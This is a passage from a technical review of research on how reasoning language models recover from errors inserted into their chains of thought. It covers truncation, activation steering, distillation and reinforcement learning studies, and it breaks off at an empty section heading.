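The new problems make it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers. The models can also answer correctly when the trace is closed at once, so they don't need further reasoning in the trace. For Qwen3-4B, the extra reasoning seems to hurt on these easy problems. It was right 63% of the time when it could continue, counting corrections in either the trace or the answer, and 81% of the time when it had to answer at once. With "Wait", the figures on the school problems are lower partly because models correct more mistakes within the trace.

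Hiding the question is meant to rule out that the models solve the problem again from scratch, but they can still do so if the wrong trace contains enough information. In the published example, the trace includes every number needed (16 eggs, 3 for breakfast, 4 for muffins and the $2 price), so the model can rebuild the problem and solve it. Telling the model to rely on its thinking doesn't rule this out either, since in the example the model writes the required phrase and then recalculates everything. The lower rates in both variants do show that the question and the trace's conclusion influence the answer.

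### A proposed mechanism for hidden correction

The study also proposes an internal mechanism. The researchers recorded a model's activations while it wrote correct answers, once after a normal trace and once after a corrupted one. They call the average difference between the two sets of activations the critique vector. Adding it to the activations of Qwen3-4B raised accuracy after an inserted mistake from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just over 50%. When they translated the vector into words, the closest matches included "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly".

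This shows that the vector influences recovery. But in the corrupted runs used for the comparison, the trace contains a mistake and the answer also contradicts the trace, so the vector could represent a tendency to depart from the trace, whether or not the model detects an error. Some evidence does point to detection. Adding the vector made all four models better at finding mistakes in solutions they were given to review, by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points on the ProcessBench dataset. Subtracting it made them worse, and a vector for the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

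Hidden correction is much rarer after a model's own mistakes. In runs without injected errors on the school problems, 4 to 18% of traces reached a wrong result, and the final answer was right in only about 5 to 11% of those cases. Simply solving the problem again could explain this difference too, since models tend to make their own mistakes on problems they find hard.

### Cutting the trace short

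Truncation tests limit re-solving by leaving the model no room to write out a new solution. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut traces after each tenth of their length and made the model answer with a single letter. They tested three Qwen3 models and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 12,032 questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro).

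| Share of the trace shown | GPQA Diamond, range over models | MMLU-Pro, range over models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8–42.3% | 40.4–50.4% |
| All | 49.0–73.1% | 61.1–79.4% |

Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the trace, so much of the useful reasoning came late. But a model that answers 50% of questions correctly without any trace can also answer 50% correctly after a mistake while ignoring the mistake. Recovery tests rarely report accuracy without a trace.

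Ballon and colleagues also replaced each trace with other text of the same length. Compared with no trace, random tokens changed accuracy by −3.9 to +4.2 points, and a trace for a different question changed it by −18.4 to +3.0 points. The drops with the wrong trace show that models don't always ignore traces that don't help. The correct tokens in random order added 0.3 to 10.8 points, while the intact trace added 18.1 to 33.1, so most of the benefit came from the reasoning rather than from individual words or numbers.

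Reasoning sometimes led a model away from the right answer. On GPQA Diamond, models answered 7 to 11% of questions correctly without a reasoning trace but incorrectly with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, the figure was 4 to 5%. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses rather than good judgement, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. A formatting quirk also affected Qwen3-8B, which put a command for boxing its answer into 27% of its traces and then tended to choose A.

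Ballon and colleagues also gave one model's partial trace to another, usually stronger, model. They used only traces from which the original model chose a wrong answer at the point where the trace was cut off. They counted a rescue when the new model answered correctly and anchoring when it repeated the same wrong answer. The table gives the ranges across model pairs on GPQA Diamond.

| | After 20% of the trace | After 80% of the trace |
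|---|---|---|
| Rescued, answering at once | 20.8–34.1% | 16.4–24.6% |
| Rescued, after more reasoning | 42.9–68.1% | 25.5–50.3% |
| Anchored, answering at once | 27.5–50.7% | 50.2–66.1% |
| Anchored, after more reasoning | 15.3–33.2% | 30.1–56.8% |

When the new model had to answer immediately after 80% of the trace, it did no better than random guessing (25%). Nearly all recovery from a long wrong trace therefore needed further written reasoning. Closing the trace immediately did no harm on the duck problem, but that problem was much easier, and the model could still write out a solution in its answer.

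A rescue doesn't always mean that the new model found an error. The original model's answer after 20% of a trace may have been wrong only because the model hadn't finished reasoning, and the new model may have just completed the work.

### Steps that do not affect the answer

Even in a correct trace, some steps contribute little to the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, which they have since revised to include newer models, call these steps decorative. They find them by slightly changing the numbers in a step and measuring how the model's confidence in its original answer changes. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier numbers changed too. If *p* is the model's probability for its original answer, the score of a step *s* is

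$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\big|p_{\text{intact}}(s) - p_{\text{intact}}(s')\big| + \big|p_{\text{altered}}(s) - p_{\text{altered}}(s')\big|\Big)$$

Here *s′* is the changed step, and the labels "intact" and "altered" refer to the earlier steps. The first difference shows whether the answer depends on the step, and the second shows whether the step can support the answer without the earlier ones. Suppose that changing a step lowers the probability from 95% to 93% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 40% to 10% when they are altered. The score is then (0.02 + 0.30)/2 = 0.16.

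Zhao and colleagues treat a reasoning step as decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of steps are decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps. A mistake inserted into a decorative step would probably leave the answer unchanged, and the test would count this as a recovery although nothing needed repair.

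The exact shares depend on the problems. If a model is almost certain of an answer from the question alone, every step gets a score close to zero, including steps it would have used on a harder problem. The checks by Yee and colleagues don't solve this, because they made sure that a changed number mattered to the written arithmetic, which the model may not have been using.

Models can also write self-checks that don't affect their answers. Zhao and colleagues changed the numbers in earlier steps but left a later, correct self-check in place, and models sometimes gave the wrong answer despite the check. When they steered the activations towards using the check, up to 51% of these answers became correct. A written correction is therefore good evidence that the model produced the right value, but it doesn't guarantee that the final answer depends on the correction.

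### Editing text and editing activations

Conversely, an answer that follows an inserted mistake may exaggerate how much the model normally relies on its written steps. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared two ways of changing the same step. They gave Qwen3-4B invented facts of the form "The *r* of X is Y" and asked it to follow chains of two to six facts, writing down each intermediate result.

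In the text edit, the researchers replaced a step's written result with a different one and let the model continue. In the internal edit, called activation patching, they left the text unchanged. They ran the model on altered facts that gave the step a different result, recorded its activations at that step, and inserted them into the original run. In both cases they knew which wrong answer the model would give if it used the changed step, so they could tell whether it depended on that step or the edit had merely disrupted it.

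Text edits produced the predicted wrong answer in 88.2% of cases, and activation patching in 76.9%. Patching a random position did so in 11.3%. The gap between text edits and activation patching was 20 percentage points for chains of two facts and about 7 for chains of six. The overall gap was similar for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, with 67.6% for text edits and 54.8% for patching.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much an answer depends on a step. This may be because a model rereads the edited text and follows it, even if it would otherwise have reached the answer another way. But part of the measured overstatement may come from the patching method. If the method worked perfectly, patching the original fact in the prompt would always change the answer, but it did so in only 83% of cases. The true overstatement for Qwen3-4B could therefore be closer to 5 points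 than 11. The task is also artificial, and both models are small.

### A scoring scheme

These results suggest a better way to score an inserted mistake. Before the test, the experimenter works out which wrong answer would follow if the model carried the mistake through and did everything else correctly. In the egg problem, where the inserted step gives 12 × 7 as 74, that answer is 44. Each continuation then falls into one of four groups:

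| Outcome | Final answer | What the continuation contains |
|---|---|---|
| Open correction | Correct | A remark that something is wrong, or the correct value or calculation |
| Silent recovery | Correct | No remark and no repair |
| Propagation | The predicted wrong answer | The wrong value carried through |
| Other failure | Any other answer, or none | A partial repair, a new mistake or an unfinished trace |

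If *O*, *S*, *P* and *X* are the shares of the four outcomes, in the order of the table, then

$$O + S + P + X = 1, \qquad R = O + S$$

The recovery rate can still be compared with those in earlier studies, and readers can see what it consists of. In the problem about Carmen, the answer of $398 is an "other failure" because carrying the mistake through would give $396.

For reasoning models, an open correction needs two more labels: whether the repair is in the trace or only in the answer after it, as in the duck problem, and whether the model mentions the mistake or just writes the right value. An overseer who reads only the trace would miss a repair that appears only in the answer, and a program that searches for "Wait" would miss a repair that the model makes without comment.

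Researchers also need to compare the rate of silent recoveries with the model's accuracy on the same questions when it must answer at once without a trace. If the recovery rate is no higher, the model may be ignoring the trace. If it is much higher, the model probably gets something useful from the trace's correct steps. Researchers can check this by closing the trace immediately after the mistake and allowing only a short final answer, so that the model can't write out a new solution.

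A program can identify propagation and most other failures from the final answer alone, but correct answers are harder to sort because they don't show whether the model noticed the mistake. Yee and colleagues couldn't build an accurate automatic annotator with the language models of 2024, so they used human annotators. Newer models may do better, but a study that uses one should still have people check a sample of its labels.

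## Recovery in pretrained models and in students trained on reasoning traces

Language models can correct some inserted mistakes before any fine-tuning or RL, and they get better at it as pretraining continues. Training a student model to imitate a teacher's traces has less predictable effects on recovery. Students trained only on correct solutions can still inherit a teacher's weak recovery, and giving them more examples of successful correction doesn't reliably improve it.

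### Inserted errors during pretraining

DeepSeek's researchers described reflection, in which a model re-examines its earlier reasoning, as a behaviour that emerges during RL. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Essential AI (2025) looked for it during pretraining. The company tested 40 checkpoints, or copies saved partway through training, of OLMo-2, an open model with versions of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

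The researchers started from correct chains of thought. For most tasks, they had DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o add small errors, such as an arithmetic slip or a faulty inference, that led to a wrong answer. For trivia questions, they used a text-similarity model instead. They checked that the altered text didn't reveal its purpose, added "Wait," at the end, and had each checkpoint continue the text.

A correction counted as explicit if the continuation pointed out the error, and implicit if it reached the right answer without doing so. The table shows the correlation between each of three measures and the logarithm of pretraining compute, where 1 would mean a perfectly regular rise.

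| Task | Altered chains | All correct answers | Correct, explicit | Correct, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 6,511 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Predicting a program's input | 605 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Predicting a program's output | 704 | 0.72 | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 9,070 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| School mathematics, cleaned version | 8,223 | 0.84 | 0.86 | −0.01 |
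| Trivia | 2,961 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Every checkpoint corrected at least one altered chain on five of the tasks, and 31 of the 40 did so on the task of predicting a program's input. The correlations are more informative, because a checkpoint needed only one success among hundreds or thousands of chains to be counted here. They measure how consistent the improvement was, but not its size.

Some of the improvement must come from better problem-solving, since later checkpoints also recall more facts and make fewer arithmetic errors. The growth in explicit corrections is harder to explain this way, because the model has to contradict the text it is continuing. For example, one 7-billion-parameter checkpoint continued a puzzle with "Wait, we forgot the cow!" after training on only 198 billion tokens.

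The true number of explicit corrections is probably higher than reported. Essential AI used DeepSeek-V3 to find them, and it missed 24 to 39% of those that human labelers identified, depending on the task. Missed corrections that led to the right answer were counted as implicit.

Sensitivity to text the model didn't write is less of a concern in tests of pretrained models than in tests of finished ones, because G. and Lindsey found almost no sign of it after pretraining alone.

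### Trigger words and the models' own errors

To see what "Wait," contributed, the researchers repeated the cleaned school mathematics test with no added word and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Even without a trigger, later checkpoints recovered more often. With "Wait," alone, accuracy fell between the other two conditions and closely followed a simple formula:

$$A_{\text{Wait}} = e\,A_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,I_{\text{none}}$$

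Here *e* is the share of continuations that point out an error, *A*ₜₒₗₔ is accuracy when the text admits a mistake, and *I*ₙₒₙₑ is the rate of implicit corrections without a trigger. If *e* is 40%, *A*ₜₒₗₔ is 60% and *I*ₙₒₙₑ is 20%, the formula gives 36%. According to this account, "Wait," helps to the extent that it gets the model to look for a mistake, and pretraining makes that response more likely. The formula is only suggestive, because the model itself determines which cases are in the explicit group.

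The checkpoints did much worse on their own errors. For each model size, the researchers collected questions that every checkpoint of that size had answered wrongly, then showed each checkpoint its own failed reasoning followed by "Wait,". The model corrected at least one error in 154 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and task. Compute had a correlation of 0.09 to 0.69 with accuracy and 0.49 to 0.88 with the rate of pointing out errors. Pretraining therefore improved the models' ability to notice their errors more reliably than their ability to fix them.

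These questions were hard by design, and some sets were small, with as few as 41. The low success rate doesn't show that the models' own errors are harder to correct than inserted ones on questions of equal difficulty.

### Pretraining on mistakes and corrections

Ordinary web text may contain few examples of someone making a mistake and immediately correcting it, because writers usually delete the mistake. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested what happens when such examples are common. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, into which a program could insert mistakes and corrections with complete reliability.

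In this experiment, a mistake means starting to compute a quantity before computing the quantities it depends on. The program inserted these mistakes at a chosen rate and followed each with a marker meaning "go back". All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained with more mistakes had fewer problems in their training data.

Training on even more mistakes gave better results. One group of models trained on problems with at most 15 operations and was tested on problems with 23. Accuracy was 78% after error-free training and 94% when the program had inserted a false start into the training data with a probability of 50% at each step. The models still made few mistakes of their own. After training at a mistake rate of 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. The researchers didn't need to exclude the mistaken tokens from the training objective, because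 training the models to predict them did no harm.

Detecting mistakes was much easier than correcting them. A model pretrained on error-free data needed only a small adjustment to judge with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute. But when Ye and colleagues used this detector to make the model rewrite faulty steps, accuracy on the hardest problems rose only from 78% to 80%.

The researchers also tried to teach the model to correct mistakes after error-free pretraining. LoRA failed, and its weakest settings made the model worse. Fine-tuning all the weights worked but took as many tokens as the original pretraining. In their conference slides for *Physics of Language Models*, the researchers say that a model "must" see mistakes in pretraining to learn correction, which is too strong because full fine-tuning also worked.

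Tsui's LoRA training on 5,306 reasoning traces did greatly reduce the self-correction blind spot. The two results are compatible if Tsui's model, like OLMo-2, had already learned some correction from web text and only needed to learn when to use it. The models trained on error-free artificial problems had not learned any correction beforehand.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about recovery, because the marker cancels each mistake before any later step depends on it, and the 94% measures ordinary problem-solving rather than recovery from an inserted error. According to the slides, using a randomly chosen later step as a fake mistake raised accuracy from 78% to 91%. A program can insert these fake mistakes without understanding the solution.

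### Students of a teacher that recovers poorly

The reasoning models in recovery tests differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which part of their training affects recovery. Li and Goyal therefore trained their own, fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters only on traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B that solved the problem correctly. The three teachers have similar benchmark scores, but AM-Thinking-32B recovers from distractions less than half as often as either of the others.

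The students of AM-Thinking-32B also recovered less often than the others. After 300 training steps the difference was statistically significant (*p* ≤ 0.005), although all the students had similar benchmark scores and made similar use of correct guidance. The gap appeared at different insertion points and also in 7-billion-parameter students. A developer who chose a teacher by its benchmark score and kept only its correct solutions would not have noticed the problem.

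A student's recovery rate can differ from its teacher's, though. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on QwQ-32B's traces, recovers from 95% of distractions, compared with 80% for its teacher. The controlled experiment shows that the choice of teacher can improve or worsen a student's recovery.

### Whether the weakness lies in reasoning style

Because the training solutions were correct, Li and Goyal infer that the weakness comes from the teacher's style of reasoning. This is plausible, but changing the teacher changes many features of the traces at once. AM-Thinking-32B's traces may be longer or shorter than the others, restate the question less often, or contain fewer abandoned approaches. The filter for correct answers may also have kept different problems for each teacher. With only one weak teacher, any of these differences could be the cause.

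A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct steps either. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a medical model before and after distillation. Its answers improved, but the share of faulty steps among those proposing or comparing diagnoses rose from 31.1% to 61.8%. The model could wrongly rule out a disease and still choose the right option. Training traces that pass a check of the final answer could also contain such errors.

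Researchers could test the style explanation by having a language model rewrite AM-Thinking-32B's traces in QwQ-32B's style, and QwQ-32B's traces in AM-Thinking-32B's style, without changing the mathematical steps. Training students on the rewritten traces would show whether weak recovery comes from the wording or the steps. All the training sets would need to cover the same problems with traces of similar length.

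An easier test would change a single habit, such as restating the question, which seemed to help models in the distraction test. If adding restatements to AM-Thinking-32B's traces made its students recover better, that would point to a much more specific cause than "style". Inserting wrong steps would also be useful, since the existing experiment tests only whether the students return to the problem after an off-topic passage.

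### Very small training sets

LIMO-32B, the model that recovered worst in mathematics, was trained on only 817 carefully selected examples. To test whether small datasets cause poor recovery, Li and Goyal trained a 3-billion-parameter model on four datasets: about 8,000 ordinary examples, the same examples plus the LIMO set, the LIMO set alone, and 600 difficult examples with long traces.

With the small sets, recovery varied widely between checkpoints of the same training run that had similar benchmark scores, and it wasn't always poor. It hardly varied with the two large sets. LIMO-32B's poor result may therefore partly reflect which checkpoint its developers released.

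The LIMO examples can't be harmful in themselves, because adding them to the larger set didn't make recovery unstable. But both small sets were highly selective, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of selection. Training on 800 examples drawn at random from the large set would separate the two. Until someone runs that test, a developer working with a small curated set should measure recovery at several checkpoints.

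### Continuing a teacher's correct solution

A student may also struggle to use a teacher's reasoning even when it is correct. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, gave Qwen3 models the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a verified correct solution to a school mathematics problem and checked whether they could finish it. They used 1,000 solutions and sampled four continuations at each length. They call the success rate "prefix recovery", but it measures how well a model uses correct reasoning, not whether it can repair mistakes.

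| Model | All solutions | "Fragile" half | "Robust" half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 71.0% | 48.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.5% | 72.5% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 91.9% | 84.8% | 99.1% |

The researchers chose half the solutions because the smallest model was likely to fail on them, and half because it was likely to complete them. Its 71.0% average is therefore not its success rate on a typical set of solutions, and some of the larger models' advantage on the half it was likely to fail on comes from selecting for its weaknesses. Larger models can also solve more of these problems without help, and the measure doesn't adjust for this.

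For the smallest model, the gap between robust and fragile solutions narrowed from 66 percentage points when it was given a quarter of the solution to 23 points when it was given three-quarters. It could often do the last part of a fragile solution but not the steps before it.

In the distraction test, by contrast, larger Qwen3 models generally recovered less often than Qwen3-1.7B. The tests used different problems, but their results suggest that continuing good reasoning and abandoning bad reasoning are separate abilities, and that a larger model can be better at one and worse at the other.

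Li, Guo and colleagues measured prefix recovery before distillation, so their measurements can't show what the students learned from it. They propose using prefix recovery to predict which students will benefit from a more resource-intensive kind of training, in which the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the token the teacher wrote. This training raised scores on olympiad problems by 4.3 points for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 2.6 points for the 1.7-billion one, but did not raise them for the 4-billion one. But they trained all the weights of the two smaller models and used LoRA for the larger ones, which could explain some of the difference.

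### More examples of successful correction

If models recover poorly because they rarely see corrections, traces that contain corrections should make good training data. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *First Try Matters* with about 6,000 mathematics problems. For each problem they had two traces by Qwen3-8B, one in which the model reached a wrong answer and later corrected it, and one in which it found the right answer first and then only confirmed it.

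They built five training sets with different shares of corrective traces and fine-tuned two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each. The table shows how often a right answer followed a wrong one in the model's trace, and the model's final accuracy on five sets of competition problems.

| Corrective traces | Llama, wrong to right | Llama, accuracy | Qwen, wrong to right | Qwen, accuracy |
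|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

The corrective traces made no consistent difference. They also did no harm, even though each trained the model to write a wrong answer first. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models trained on mistakes rarely go on to make them.

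In a related experiment, Kang and colleagues trained models on traces cut off at different points, from the first stated answer to the sixth, keeping the total number of training tokens the same. Models trained on traces with six stated answers were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on traces with one. Almost all of the gain, 3.75 points, came from getting the first answer right. Changing the answer later contributed only 0.3 points, although the models wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens after their first answer.

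This is good evidence against collecting more traces in which a model changes its final answer, but weaker evidence against training on corrections in general. The measure starts only after the model has stated an answer, so it misses every error the model repairs before then. Better recovery in the middle of a solution would improve the first answer, which is where the gains were.

Even the set without corrective traces consisted of long solutions with repeated answer checks, so the comparison is between checks that found an error and checks that didn't. Tsui instead compared a model before and after it had learned from any such traces. The mistakes in the corrective traces also came from Qwen3-8B, and the students might not make the same ones.

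### Feedback on the student's own text

Exposure bias explains why imitation alone may leave a student unprepared for its own mistakes. Suppose that at each step, a student has a small chance ε of leaving the paths its teacher would take, and that it never finds its way back. The chance that it has left by step *l* is at most *l*ε, so the expected number of affected steps in a trace of *L* steps is at most

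$$\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon + \dots + L\varepsilon = \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

With 100 steps and ε = 0.1%, that is about five affected steps, compared with 0.1 if the student always returned immediately. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) uses this kind of argument to explain why early mistakes compound in distilled models. The paper applies the quadratic growth to the distance between the teacher's and student's distributions over whole traces. The number of affected steps can grow quadratically, but that distance can't exceed *L*ε.

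On-policy distillation addresses the problem by letting the student write the trace. The teacher then reads the student's text and, at every position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_t\,\|\,p_t\big)$$

Here *T* is the length of the trace, and *qₜ* and *pₜ* are the teacher's and student's distributions for token *t*, both based on what the student has written so far. As *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) explains, the method changes which prefixes receive the teacher's feedback. In the egg problem, a student might write "12 × 7 = 74." If the teacher gives "Wait" a 60% probability of coming next and the student gives it 2%, training raises the student's probability. If the teacher rarely makes this mistake, its own traces would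 rarely include the correction.

The student can learn to recover this way only if the teacher would recover from the student's mistake. In a variant called on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student's original model that also sees a reference solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) tested such teachers on student traces cut off just after an error that two judge models had both found. Seeing the solution raised the teachers' recovery rate by 22.5 to 26.0 percentage points, while seeing the solution to a different problem lowered it. But a teacher with the solution can solve the problem again without identifying the error.

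*Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that teachers given a reference solution often copy from it. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 71.7% to 99.2% with a reference solution, but 75.8% remained after the researchers excluded answers that relied on a conclusion the model had taken from the reference without deriving or checking it. In one response on the 2025 AIME, the model wrote "But why 56?" and then accepted the number because it was in the reference.

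### Learning from repaired traces

To give the student feedback it can use, Shen and colleagues repair its own failed attempts:

1. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, finds the earliest serious error and replaces that step with a correct one that fits the student's approach.
2. The student continues from the repaired step. If it fails again, the other model repairs the next error, for a limited number of rounds.
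3. If the student reaches the right answer, the teacher receives an explanation of each error and gives feedback on the student's original, faulty step. It also gives weaker feedback on the correct reasoning before it.
4. If the repairs fail, the teacher gives feedback on the whole original attempt with the reference solution in view.

Of 100 failed attempts by Qwen3-1.7B, 51 ended correctly after the first error was repaired, 85 after at most two repairs and 95 after at most three. These figures don't measure Qwen3-1.7B's own ability to recover, because the model that wrote the repairs could see the reference solution.

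Training on the repairs improved average scores on three competitions, each with 30 problems.

| Model | Before training | Self-distillation with reference | Training on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% | 40.3% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3% | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.7% | 63.3% | 66.9% |

The improvement over ordinary self-distillation is similar at all three sizes, but it isn't very certain. For the largest model, the improvement comes entirely from one competition. The paper describes the scores for training on repairs as averages over three training runs, but all nine competition scores are multiples of 1/120, as expected from a single run with four answers to each of 30 problems.

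It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better recovery. When the repairs succeed, the teacher's feedback covers the reasoning up to and including the faulty step, but not what the student wrote afterwards, so it mainly teaches the student to avoid the error. When continuing from the correct part of failed attempts, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 54.8% of the time, compared with 46.5% after ordinary self-distillation and 30.3% before training. Those prefixes end before the error, so this test again measures how well the model uses correct reasoning.

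*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) gives more direct evidence about recovery, from agents that answer questions with tools, carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, or shop online. Its researchers trained Qwen3-14B in four ways and had every version resume from the same 100 histories for each task, all containing mistakes by the original model. The version trained on the student's histories with the teacher's corrective actions fixed the most errors and completed the most tasks. The version trained purely to imitate the teacher did better than the one trained on the student's own histories and actions when starting a task from scratch, but the two did about equally well when resuming after a mistake.

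These training histories contained the student's own mistakes, unlike the corrective traces that Kang and colleagues used. That may be why correction helped here but not in their study, although the tasks also differ, and an agent often sees the result of a bad action before it chooses the next one. One could test this explanation directly by fine-tuning one student on mathematics traces that correct its own errors and another on traces that correct a different model's errors.

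## What reinforcement learning adds to recovery

RL should in principle train recovery better than imitating clean traces does, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes and earns a reward only if it still reaches the right answer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) traces this idea, which predates reasoning models, to a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and colleagues to use RL against exposure bias.

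GRPO shows how this could work. It gives trace *i* in a group the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *rᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in the trace receives the same score. Suppose a model answers the egg problem eight times. Six attempts contain no mistake, one writes 12 × 7 = 74 and then corrects it, and one carries the 74 through to a final answer of 44. The seven correct attempts score +0.38 each and the failed one scores −2.65. Training then makes the correction more likely and carrying the mistake through less likely. The mistake itself appears in one rewarded and one penalised trace, and on balance it becomes less likely too.

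This reward isn't specific to recovery, though. A model can also get more reward by making fewer mistakes, and a model that rarely makes mistakes gets little practice at repairing them.

### RL on students that recovered poorly

Li and Goyal tested the effect of RL on the two smaller students of AM-Thinking-32B, both of which had inherited their teacher's weak recovery. They trained both students with GRPO on a set of mathematics problems, starting from a checkpoint at which further fine-tuning no longer helped.

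Recovery from off-topic passages rose by 15.3 to 28.9%, benchmark scores by 5.4 to 7.6%, and the students' use of correct guidance by 8.3 to 8.7%. Li and Goyal do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. From a starting rate of 50%, for example, a relative increase of 15.3% would be less than 8 points. In either case, the two students caught up with the other two teachers' students, and another hundred steps of fine-tuning brought no comparable gain.

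This is good evidence that RL improved recovery in these students, because the comparison holds the base model and the earlier training fixed. Some of the gain could come from greater general reliability, since the benchmark scores rose too. The students also started out unusually weak at recovery, which left plenty of room for improvement.

Li and Goyal suggest that RL helped because it exposes a model to failed attempts and rewards recovery, but they did not test this. The explanation also doesn't quite fit the test. A model may make many mistakes while solving a problem, but it will rarely switch to a different problem halfway through, so the students would have had little direct practice with off-topic passages. Perhaps RL taught them the simpler habit of working on the question, since nothing else earns a reward.

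The students may instead have benefited from training on their own text, whatever the reward. Fine-tuning the same students on their own correct traces would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Two RL-trained descendants of one model

A second comparison comes from the 15 models in the distraction test. Two of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B and DeepMath-1.5B, are versions of R1-Qwen-1.5B that their developers trained further with RL, each on a different set of mathematics problems.

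| | R1-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B | DeepMath-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery, mathematics | 60.6% | 82.4% | 88.0% |
| Recovery, mathematics, distraction at the start | 44.0% | 61.5% | 71.5% |
| Recovery, mathematics, first paragraph kept | 89.5% | 95.2% | 97.8% |
| Recovery, coding | 40.6% | 65.1% | 74.6% |
| Success with correct guidance, hard mathematics | 28.4% | 29.8% | 27.1% |

The gain in mathematics can't come from better problem-solving, because all three models had already solved these questions in eight out of eight attempts. The improvement also extends to coding, although both developers used mathematics problems for RL. The models' use of correct guidance hardly changed, so RL didn't make them better at handling every kind of inserted text.

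In the third row, the trace kept its first paragraph, which usually restates the question. R1-Qwen-1.5B then recovered 89.5% of the time without any RL, slightly more often than either descendant did in the original test. The two descendants' leads over it shrank from 22 and 27 points to 6 and 8. Much of what RL added may therefore be the ability to return to a question that the trace hasn't restated. This reading is tentative because the follow-up experiment had some unexplained results.

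AM-Thinking-32B shows that RL doesn't guarantee good recovery. Its developers trained it with RL on 54,000 mathematics and coding questions after distillation, yet it recovers only 33.4% of the time. Qwen3-32B, which learned to reason through RL without distillation, recovers 71.8% of the time, less often than the three distilled Qwen3 models in the test. Li and Goyal found no consistent advantage for RL across the 15 models.

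These models also differ in size, base model, training data and their state before RL. Nobody has published a recovery rate for AM-Thinking-32B before its RL stage, so RL may have improved it from an even lower level. Its low recovery rate is still puzzling, because RL fixed the same weakness in its student models.

### Agents after a wrong action

Experiments with agents can test more specifically whether RL improves recovery more than it improves ordinary decisions. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO on two tasks. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid while avoiding holes, and the researchers could calculate the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent writes code over several turns, and the researchers scored each version of the code by the share of tests it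 passed.

One experiment sampled 16 actions from each version of the model in identical situations and compared their average quality. It then repeated the comparison in situations where a wrong action had just been inserted.

| | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| RL version chose better actions, ordinary situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| RL version chose better actions, after a wrong action | 65.7% | 67.3% |
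| Task completed after a wrong action, before RL | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Task completed after a wrong action, after RL | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The RL version chose slightly worse single actions in ordinary situations, but after a wrong action its choices were better about two-thirds of the time. Its higher completion rates alone would be weak evidence that RL improves recovery specifically, since RL also raised success on undisturbed tasks. The difference in single actions is stronger evidence, because a general improvement would have appeared in both kinds of situation.

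The reward can explain why ordinary decisions got no better. It depends only on whether the agent finishes within its turn limit, so a mistake that the agent repairs in time doesn't lower it. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole tasks rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, RL's advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

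Better recovery can therefore come with less careful decisions, which is a bad tradeoff for an agent whose actions are hard to undo. Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by varying the number of turns during training.

RL may also have taught Qwen3-4B to use the feedback that follows a bad move or a faulty program, rather than to find mistakes in its own text.

### Histories filled with wrong answers

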